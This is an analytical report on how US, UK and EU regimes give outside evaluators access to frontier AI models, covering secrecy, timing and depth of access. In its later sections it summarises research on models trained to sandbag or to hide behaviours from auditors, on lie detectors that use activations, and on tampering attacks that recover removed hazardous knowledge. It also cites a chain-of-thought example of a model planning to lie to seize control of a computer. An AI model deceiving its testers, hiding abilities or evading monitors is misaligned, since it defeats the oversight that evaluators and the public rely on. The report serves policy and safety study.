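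The administration used such a power that same month, when it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls effectively took both models off the market, and the administration then worked with Anthropic on security before making them available again. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, recounts this episode and the government's later work with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6. After the controls on Mythos 5, a developer may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review. Developers also have incentives to take part. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) lists the chance to influence the choice of trusted partners and to build credibility with national security agencies.

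The order is narrower than CAISI's agreements because its benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

The order also weakened CAISI's position. In May, NIST had called CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, but the order, issued four weeks later, did not mention it. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, is to be consulted on the design of the process, which BGR identifies as an addition to the May draft. But the order does not list Commerce among those the NSA director is to consult about a particular model. The Journal reported that some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. Their complaint seems fair about cyber tests. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*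 (2026) described the order as the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation, which overlooks the agreements CAISI had announced in May.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, assess the evaluation standards, while security-cleared agencies would still make the final decision. These centres have the necessary staff and secure buildings, and they do not depend on funding from developers. But they do depend on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

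### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to turn the voluntary process into a detailed framework. A White House official said the agencies had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

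The framework should contain the rules that matter most to a developer: how the government will protect a model from theft, who may use it and for what, and which trusted partners will get early access. The administration decided to show these rules only to participating companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

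Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping the NSA's hacking tasks secret is easy to justify. If they were published, developers could train their models to pass or fail them, and attackers might learn which techniques work. This reasoning does not apply to rules on confidentiality or on who qualifies as a partner. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official told Axios that "unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast" the details to everyone.

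Because of this secrecy, a small developer cannot tell from public documents whether its next model is likely to be covered, and a hospital or bank cannot tell how to become a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign government would qualify for early access, a question that became urgent for Britain the following month.

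### The UK agreements

UK AISI has no legal power to obtain a model. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it told Parliament that partnerships with frontier companies enabled the institute to run its tests. By late April 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI's figure of more than 40 counts evaluations rather than models, so the two numbers cannot be compared to tell which body has done more.

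The institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has published memoranda with three of the largest developers. All three are voluntary and not legally binding, and what they offer the institute differs:

- In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides undertake to continue a "research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems.
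- DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is more tentative. The collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute.
- DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) goes furthest. Google DeepMind is to provide "priority technical access to its frontier models" during a term of 36 months.

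None of the three requires access before release or access to every model. Even "priority" access does not specify how early the institute gets a model or what it can do with it. Anthropic was therefore acting within its memorandum, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed, when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release.

The memoranda also build on the institute's older partnerships with the companies. For example, the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes two years of collaboration, including model testing, and announces a separate research memorandum. The terms of these older partnerships do not appear to be public. Most of the day-to-day rules for testing are presumably in partnership documents like these or in arrangements for individual models.

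Testing is a small part of the published memoranda. OpenAI and DSIT also agreed to explore AI infrastructure in Britain, and Google DeepMind may offer engineers to help government departments. The ministry is thus seeking investment and expertise from the same companies whose goodwill it depends on for access to models. The Google DeepMind memorandum provides that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitive processes such as procurement. That is a sensible safeguard against one conflict of interest, but a minister could still worry that an embarrassing test result might lead a company not to build a data centre in Britain.

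After a test, the institute suggests ways to strengthen the model's safeguards and informs government policy. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of such work with UK AISI and CAISI in autumn 2025. Unlike CAISI, the UK institute has continued to publish findings in 2026, including its results for Claude Mythos Preview.

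Several groups have proposed giving this work a basis in law. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn the institute into a regulator with powers to enforce safety standards, and says the government had already promised to make it a statutory body. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

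The government has not accepted either proposal. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended voluntary testing in August but declined to rule out legislation (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). In September the government declined to back a bill to ban developing superintelligent AI but left open narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Those could include compulsory testing, but the government did not commit to it.

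The table compares the UK arrangements with the two US channels.

| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | UK AISI agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | CAISI and individual developers | Federal agencies and developers that choose to take part | UK AISI or DSIT and individual developers |
| What the developer offers | New models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | Early access to covered frontier models | Access that varies by developer and by model |
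| What the government does | Tests national security capabilities and gives feedback | Measures hacking ability and helps choose trusted partners | Tests capabilities and safeguards and suggests improvements |
| Who sees the results | The developer and government agencies; public reports paused in June 2026 | Government agencies, with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The developer and the UK government; the public sees some findings |
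| What appears to be unpublished | Text of the agreements and recent results | Benchmark, threshold and framework | Detailed terms of testing and some results |

### The dispute over British access

The first serious test of these arrangements came in autumn 2026. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads.

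A senior US official justified the request to Politico by saying that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The policy might also explain why Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 earlier that month, if it was already in place as the official implied, but neither the company nor the White House has confirmed a link. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

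There is some logic to this, but it supports little more than a short delay before release. A model that excels at finding software flaws gives its first users time to repair their own systems, and every extra recipient is another place from which the model could leak. Once the companies had launched the models, however, anyone could use the public versions to look for flaws, so a restriction on the UK institute could protect only special versions, such as those without safeguards.

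The request followed the same sequence as the June order, under which the US government gets a model first and trusted partners get it later. It treated an allied government's testing institute much like any other recipient. None of the three published UK memoranda covers a request from another government. None is binding either, so the institute had no contractual right to access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters account of the report, said American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not commented. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the reversal a big win for the UK and reported that ministers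 were preparing to push for international regulation of AI.

The reported reversal was a limited win because it allows developers to share their models but does not require them to, so the institute must again ask each company for access. The White House could also make the same request about the next model.

### CAISI's independence

CAISI's director was dismissed within days of being hired in April 2026. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). NIST's director has served as acting head since then. CAISI's full name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since the autumn.

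On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the official explanation was that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre.

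The Associated Press reported in November, relying on two former officials, that CAISI staff were answering informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), may describe the same plan or a broader change. Critics worried that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, but they did not allege that anyone had already changed a result. Others argued that a closer link to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget.

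CAISI has always answered to the president through the Commerce Secretary, so the move to the White House matters mainly because it concentrates more decisions among fewer people. Cairncross reportedly took part in the instruction to stop publishing, his office asked developers to withhold models from Britain, and he advises the NSA director on which models the June order covers. With CAISI officials also reporting to him, one political appointee would have influence over what the government tests, who else may test it and what the public hears.

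In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. Findings that stay inside government do little to pressure developers or reassure the public, and outside researchers struggle to spot flaws in tests they never see.

### Arguments over voluntary agreements

Speed is the clearest advantage of voluntary agreements. The US and UK institutes were testing unreleased models in 2024, before the EU Code existed. The parties can also revise an agreement without waiting for a legislature, and CAISI drafted its 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. But officials can withdraw cooperation just as quickly. A single request from the White House interrupted British access, whereas removing a statutory right of access would have required legislation.

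Supporters can also cite the government's specialists, who have access to classified information. This is a strong argument for involving a government institute but a weaker one for making the arrangement voluntary, because the same specialists could test models that developers were legally required to provide.

The argument from trust is harder to answer. Companies may be more willing to share a version of a model without safeguards, or to discuss its weaknesses frankly, if its testers cannot punish them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that UK AISI should not become a regulator because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give CAISI more money and backing, which is some evidence that companies value such a tester.

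That objection applies most strongly to ControlAI's proposal, which would make the institute itself the regulator. A law could instead give a separate body the power to require access and leave the testing to the institute. Developers might still be less candid if they expected the institute to pass its findings to the regulator. However, the current arrangement also depends on candour from companies, which may decline to take part.

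Critics of the US arrangements focus on secrecy. The Next Web argues that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a government preview amount to a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies cannot publicly challenge. This overstates the order's legal effect, since a developer may lawfully release a model without taking part, but it more accurately describes the practical position of a company that fears export controls. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* instead argues that, judging from leaks, the framework does not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety.

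Voluntary agreements can be public. The UK institute's work is also voluntary, and it publishes results, as CAISI did until June 2026. The UK's published memoranda are vague, but they let outsiders see how little the companies have promised. CAISI could publish its agreements and a summary of each evaluation while withholding details that would help an attacker. But publication, like access, now depends on what officials and companies happen to prefer.

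A government can also interfere with a statutory body by replacing its head or cutting its budget. A statute could still help by setting a fixed term for the director, a duty to publish and a right of access that the White House could not suspend informally. But it would take time to pass and might lock in methods that evaluators are still developing. To address this, the Tony Blair Institute proposes a narrow law that leaves technical details, including the terms of model access, to expert bodies that can update them.

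## What evaluators are allowed to see and use

The EU Code is the only one of the five regimes that lists what an outside evaluator should receive. Under Appendix 3.5, evaluators are to receive "adequate" access, information and resources, with the details in Appendix 3.4. The items there range from a model's internal activations to engineering support. But many are required only "as appropriate", and the developer initially decides what is appropriate. The Seoul Commitments, SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no level of access, and no public text of a government testing agreement guarantees one.

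### The list in Appendix 3.4

Appendix 3.4 applies to every team that evaluates a model, including the developer's own staff, so Samwald and colleagues start from the same list for internal and external evaluators. The appendix also covers the time teams have for evaluation.

| Item | What it is | What it can add to ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | The numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt | Signs of deception that the answer does not show |
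| Gradients | Numbers showing how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output | A systematic search for inputs that defeat the safeguards |
| Logits | The model's raw scores for every possible next word or word fragment | The probability of a rare harmful answer |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning a model writes before it answers | Whether a poor answer reflects inability, refusal or a plan |
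| Version with the fewest safeguards | For example, a helpful-only model | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| Specifications, including the system prompt | The intended behaviour, and the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation | Whether a refusal comes from an instruction rather than a lack of ability |
| Relevant training data | The material the model learned from | Which dangerous subjects it covered, and whether it included the test questions |
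| Test sets and past results | The developer's earlier evaluations | Gaps in those evaluations, and results that conflict with the outsider's |
| Compute budget | Computing power to run the model | Long runs, parallel runs and repeats |
| Engineering support | Help with software and test environments | Bugs and refusals that make the model look weaker than it is |

An evaluator with access to the logits can calculate the probability of a rare harmful answer directly by multiplying the probabilities of its successive word fragments. This works only for answers the evaluator thinks to check, so it does not replace open-ended testing.

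The value of the chain of thought depends on what the model writes in it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes that it will lie to a user to get full control of the user's computer, even though its final message to that user might look harmless. But a model may reason in a form that people cannot follow, or without writing anything down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that even readable and honest reasoning helps only if the person or program monitoring it can use it to catch the dangerous behaviour.

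The written information can save an evaluator from basic mistakes. Past results may show that the developer tested the model only with its safeguards on, which would understate the danger if users later found a way around them. Engineering support also helps prevent mistakes, because a zero caused by a crashed test environment looks the same as a zero from an agent that lacks the skill.

The list does not name the model's weights. Its last item, "other technical details", could include them, but a developer can supply activations, gradients and logits from its own servers without handing over a copy of the model. The list also omits fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples. Appendix 3.2 gives fine-tuning as an example of how evaluators can draw out a model's full abilities. The developer could run this training on examples the evaluator supplies, again without handing over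 the model.

### How much access is adequate

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It does not define "adequate". Under the glossary, "including" introduces a minimum set of items, which would make the list in Appendix 3.4 a minimum. However, "as appropriate" immediately follows "including" there, so the minimum depends on the circumstances.

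It is unclear how much of the sentence "as appropriate" qualifies. The sentence provides for access "including, as appropriate," to activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, and then, after a comma, to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer could argue that "as appropriate" applies to all of these. The better reading is probably that an evaluator should normally get the less protected version, because the glossary says that references to a "model" in risk assessment generally cover versions with limited or no safeguards, and the Code provides for outsiders to get such versions after release without the same qualifier.

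By a more practical test, access is insufficient if it does not let outside evaluators meet the Code's standards for their work. They must conduct that work "pursuant to this Appendix 3", which requires scientific rigour, strong efforts to draw out the model's abilities, and checks on whether safeguards withstand attack. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model.

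Alder, the invented company, needs an outside CBRN test for its new model. If it gave evaluators only the public chatbot, with all its filters on, that would almost certainly be inadequate. Evaluators could probably test whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work if they had a helpful-only version with its hidden reasoning, the system prompt, past results and a generous compute budget.

Loss of control is harder to test with the same package, because the evaluator wants to know whether the model is hiding something. Appendix 3.2 requires techniques that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers. Alder would have a weak case for refusing to share the hidden reasoning for this test. It could more easily defend withholding activations, since researchers still disagree about how much activations help.

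*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* tries to make the standard concrete by matching three levels of access to the three standards in the glossary:

- Best practice means queries before release, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought, the option to switch off filters, and copies of the model from earlier in its training.
- The state of the art adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, output probabilities and the responses of the safety filters.
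- More innovative practice adds full activations and gradients, and the ability to change the objective used in fine-tuning.

The paper treats the best-practice level as the minimum under the Code and the state-of-the-art level as achievable for frontier companies today. This is a useful starting point, but a developer could use it to argue that access to activations goes beyond what the Code expects, even though Appendix 3.4 names them. The best-practice standard is also somewhat circular, because the glossary defines it by what developers of these models accept among themselves. If they all gave external evaluators little access, they could present that as best practice. The Code's opening recitals partly address this problem by stating that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

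The Signatory makes the first decision about evaluators' access, but its Model Report must describe the access and resources it gave both to its own teams and to outsiders, so the AI Office can compare them. Alternatively, the Signatory can have the evaluators describe their own access directly to the Office. If Alder's staff worked with activations for two months and the outsiders had only a chat window, Alder would have to explain why the same risk called for such different tools. In a statement on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who led the drafting urged the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops. A list of typical access for each of the four main risks would settle many disputes over what evaluators should get.

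### The security reservation

Appendix 3.5 grants access "without prejudice to Appendix 4.4, point (1)". This exception is quite narrow. It covers background checks on employees and contractors who could read or alter the weights of an unreleased model, or the systems that control access to those weights. A developer may therefore insist on vetting an evaluator before granting such access. The point is not grounds for turning away an evaluator who passes, and an evaluator who only sends queries through a secured interface would probably not need a check.

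A developer might also cite risks to the model's security as a reason to offer less deep access, since Appendix 3.4 requires developers to take those risks into account when they judge how much access is adequate. But the same sentence requires them to "implement appropriate security measures for the evaluations", so a developer should at least consider a safer way to provide the access before refusing it.

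### The ban on watching the test

Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. Developers commonly keep records of how people use their models, so following this rule means treating evaluators differently from customers.

Without the ban, a developer could store the questions and train its next model on them, and the model would then score well whether or not it had become safer. The developer could also fix the model's responses to the exact prompts that produced harmful answers and leave the underlying weakness in place. Either way, the evaluator would have to write a new test, which is expensive in fields such as biology, where few people can write good questions. The questions may also be sensitive. For example, a government specialist's questions about weapons could reveal what the government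 knows or worries about.

A developer that could read the transcripts as they came in might also prepare a rebuttal before the evaluator had finished, or tighten the filters halfway through the test. The ban covers storage and analysis whatever the developer's motive, so the evaluator doesn't have to prove that anyone misused the data.

Evaluators will often have good reasons to let the developer look at and keep inputs and outputs from their tests. Engineers can hardly diagnose a failed run without looking at its outputs. A Model Report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If this requirement covers outside evaluations, the developer needs the evaluators' permission to keep those samples. The Code does not say whether a developer can make permission a condition of access. A developer that refused to let anyone test the model without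 a blanket waiver would comply with the rule's wording but defeat its purpose.

### The other regimes

CAISI comes closest to the EU list in practice. NIST says developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which is one of the most valuable kinds of access in Appendix 3.4. But developers do this by choice, and one could offer CAISI a model with all its safeguards next time without breaking any published rule. In Britain, even Google DeepMind's promise of "priority" access doesn't specify how deep that access will be.

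Under the Seoul Commitments, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, Alder could let an outsider use the public chatbot for an afternoon and count the session as outside testing.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that developers decide how much access third parties get to frontier systems, and often allow only API queries. It describes access to internals, source code, training data and the developer's own results as "highly limited", and cites testing by CAISI and UK AISI as examples of deeper access. Professional standards do not define the required access much more precisely. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", which resembles the EU's purpose-based test and leaves a similar amount to negotiation.

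### Does deeper access change the findings?

The research case for deeper access is clearest when evaluators are assessing the worst a model could do. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge to a small open-weight model. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of attack that only changed the prompt and six that altered the model's activations or weights. The prompt attacks recovered less than a third of the lost performance in every case. Altering the model recovered more than two-thirds in seven of the eight cases, and the exception was a method that had left the model barely fluent.

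An evaluator who could only send prompts would have concluded that most of these methods worked. That would be wrong for a model whose weights are public or might leak. It could also be too optimistic for a closed model, because Che and colleagues found that the success of some attacks on the weights and activations predicted the success of attacks through prompts. Testing a model under harsher conditions than it will normally face can therefore warn of weaknesses that nobody has yet found a prompt to exploit.

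Detecting sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, is harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind contest between two teams from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests, and the other team had to identify those two. With 160 person-hours, prompts, transcripts and access to activations, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three normal models as sandbaggers.

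The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on correct answers restored the full performance of the underperforming models, but it sometimes also improved the ones that were not sandbagging, which made it hard to tell them apart. Training is still useful for capability evaluations, because an evaluator assessing how dangerous a model could be does not need to prove that it was hiding anything, as long as training brings out the hidden ability. The exact scores mean little, because the contest involved few models and only one team of testers, and people had deliberately trained the models to deceive.

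Access to activations did not help the testers enough in that contest, and results from a larger study are also discouraging. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per run about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It gave the model unfinished text to continue outside the usual chat format, using a wide variety of openings generated by a second AI model.

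Tools that read or altered activations helped somewhat on the models that were easiest to investigate, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. These results were partly due to the investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5. Some tools produced useful evidence, but the agent used them too little, could not separate signal from noise, or did not draw the right conclusion. A more capable investigator might do better.

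The winning tools rely on access beyond a normal chat window, so this is not evidence that the public product is enough. They let the investigator write the start of the model's reply, have the model write the user's side of a conversation, or drop the chat format altogether. A developer may have to enable these forms of access, but has less reason to withhold them than activations, because they reveal much less about how the model works.

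In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far one resource can replace another. In one experiment, they trained small detectors to tell when four open-weight language models were lying. They scored each detector by how reliably it ranked lies as more suspicious than honest replies, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output (one stage of the model's internal calculations) raised the score by 0.13 on average. Access to each deeper layer added 0.01 or less.

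More data narrowed the gap but did not close it. A detector trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layer averaged 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of one trained on 100 transcripts with access to a single layer. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score reached 0.98. The gain from full access varied widely between models. It was 0.21 for a model from Mistral but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma.

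The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one type of lie, deeper access made the result worse. This is most likely because the detectors had learned features specific to the training examples. An evaluator of a new frontier model won't know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably the more relevant figure.

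Other tasks gave different results. When Goyal and colleagues estimated whether small classifiers treated two groups differently, more data and larger detectors mattered more than access, because the outputs already contained the answer. In a third experiment, a simulated developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input from the one submitted. A detector that saw only the final prediction did no better than chance. Seeing the raw score helped, as did seeing the hidden layers, mainly those nearest the input and output. These classifiers were tiny compared with a frontier model, but the experiment is relevant to anyone who tests a model through its developer's interface and has to trust that the answers are real.

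Together, the studies support the Code's decision to make access depend on the risk and the evaluation method. They give strong reasons to provide a version of the model without safeguards and the ability to fine-tune when an evaluator wants to find the limits of a model's abilities. For deception, logits and one or two hidden layers seem a reasonable starting point, while the case for access to every layer is weaker. Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models. *Expanding External Access* reported in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted full access to the internals of a closed model, so the benefit for the most advanced systems is still largely a guess.

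### Developers' objections and the technical answers

Developers worry about losing both the model and the knowledge behind it. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. An open letter backed by AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set conditions in response, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that both companies feared evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. Precautions under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

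*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sets out more specific dangers. An evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and some of its design from output probabilities. Activations and gradients make this easier, and in extreme cases might allow someone to reconstruct parts of the weights. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies may also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

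These risks are real, but developers already accept some of them from paying customers. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use an ordinary API to infer a model's characteristics, extract some of its training data or train a rival model on its answers. A vetted evaluator under contract seems a smaller threat than an anonymous customer with the same access. Strict controls make more sense for unreleased models and helpful-only versions, because customers never have access to those.

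Most technical safeguards for evaluator access keep the model on the developer's machines. An evaluator can use a structured interface to run approved tools on the model's activations or order a round of fine-tuning, without being able to download the weights. For the most sensitive work, the evaluator can come to the developer's offices. Developers can also limit each account to the files needed for one task and set it to expire automatically.

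More ambitious methods would require less trust on both sides. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer where an evaluator could run a private test on a private model without either side seeing the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data behind it. But enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and these methods need to become more efficient before they can reliably handle very large models.

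Security measures can also interfere with the evaluation. The Code suggests limiting the rate of a model's output to make its weights harder to steal, but an evaluator running thousands of tests may need those limits raised. Logs of everything an evaluator does would help detect theft, but would also record inputs and outputs that the developer is not allowed to store without permission. One compromise would be to log who connected, when and with which tools, but not the content of the tests. Employees who watch the evaluators work may also learn the test questions.

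Supervision also takes staff time, often in the busy weeks before a release. Standard terms and a single contact person would reduce the burden, and larger developers can presumably afford both.

Technology such as enclaves can hide a company's secrets from an evaluator, but it is less help when the evaluator needs to see those secrets to judge a model's risk. One of Reuters' sources said that what laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to that risk. For instance, a training method might give a company its lead over competitors and also explain why its model's written reasoning is unreliable.

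## When testing happens and how long it lasts

Under the EU Code, outside evaluators must finish their tests before the developer places the model on the EU market. No public text in the other regimes sets a date for an outside test. The Seoul Commitments leave the timing to each company, the June executive order caps the time the US government gets, and the two state laws set a deadline only for a report. None of the five regimes clearly requires a company to bring in outside evaluators while only its own staff use a model.

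### The EU deadline

Three provisions of the Code together require outside testing to finish before a model is released. Appendix 3, which contains the duty to use outside evaluators, applies "during the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". Measure 1.2 requires a Signatory to carry out that process before placing the model on the market, and Measure 4.2 permits the release only if the Signatory has judged the risks acceptable.

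The deadline applies only to the EU market. A developer that launched a model in the US in March and in the EU in April could have external evaluators test it between the two launches, while American customers were already using it.

If the tests show an unacceptable risk, the Signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again. It may keep any parts of the earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". For example, if evaluators found that a model could help build a weapon, they would probably have to test the model with the new safeguards, but the Signatory could keep the earlier results on manipulation.

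Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so evaluators may test a version that customers never use. Samwald and colleagues do not say how close the tested version must be to the final one, but they require the safety margin in the release decision to allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment". A developer that trained its model for another month after the evaluation would need a wide margin or a new test.

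### Why 20 business days is only an example

Appendix 3.4 entitles evaluators to enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests competently. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

The Code requires Signatories to allow enough time for testing and gives 20 days as an example. An evaluator rerunning an automated hacking test from the previous model might need only a week. A study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work could take months, because it has to recruit the novices first, so 20 days would be too few. Still, the words "at least" and "most" give the example some weight, and a Signatory that allowed five days for a new test would have to explain to the AI Office why its case was unusual.

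It is less clear whether days spent preparing without the model count. Evaluators can do much of the design work without it, so a developer might claim to have given 20 days when the evaluator spent 15 preparing and had the model for five. Five days with the model would rarely be enough, because debugging, running and analysing a test all depend on the model's outputs.

The Code also does not say whether an evaluator that covers all four main risks should get 20 days in total or 20 for each. The appendix bases the time on "the systemic risk" and the method, which suggests setting it separately for each risk. Separate teams could still test different risks during the same four weeks.

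### When a test has to be repeated

A Signatory must repeat the full assessment after release in two situations, one of which is when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, a serious incident involving a similar model and better evaluation methods. A model may therefore need a new assessment even if its developer has not changed it.

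If the Signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before it offers the changed version. If something else prompts the assessment, such as researchers publishing a better way to draw out hidden abilities, the Signatory should finish within "a reasonable amount of time". The model may stay on the market in the meantime, as long as the Signatory still judges the risks acceptable.

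The other situation is the six-monthly update. A Signatory must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed since the last report.
- The Signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month.
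- The model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the Signatory has identified.

The exception for an unchanged model is narrow, because connecting the model to a new tool could be enough to disqualify it. The exception for an imminent successor favours companies that release models often. A company that launched a stronger model every six months might never have to produce a six-monthly update.

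An update is based on a full assessment, which includes outside evaluation, but the Signatory can again reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. It therefore does not always need a new outside test. A Signatory that had only improved its model's French could probably rely on last year's outside test for biological weapons, but one that had trained its model on software security would need a new outside test for cyber offence unless an exemption applied. The Code sets no expiry date for a test, so a Signatory can rely on the result for as long as it can justify doing so.

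### Timing in the other regimes

The Seoul Commitments mention an earlier stage than any other regime. In the copy archived by AGORA, companies undertake to assess risks before deployment "and, as appropriate, before and during training". But this timing applies to the company's own risk assessment, and the sentence about external evaluations does not specify when they happen. Before training there is no model to test, so an outsider could only review plans and forecasts. During training, an outsider could test partly trained versions if the company thought it appropriate.

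The White House order provides for government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Access is voluntary and 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could offer three days or none. Thirty consecutive days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the longest window under the order is about as long as the shortest period suitable for most tests under the EU Code. The 14 days that some in the industry wanted would have contained ten weekdays.

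The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although The Record described them as running up to public release. It is hard to tell who counts as a partner because, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out, the order does not define the term. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, note that the public release usually follows the partner phase, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

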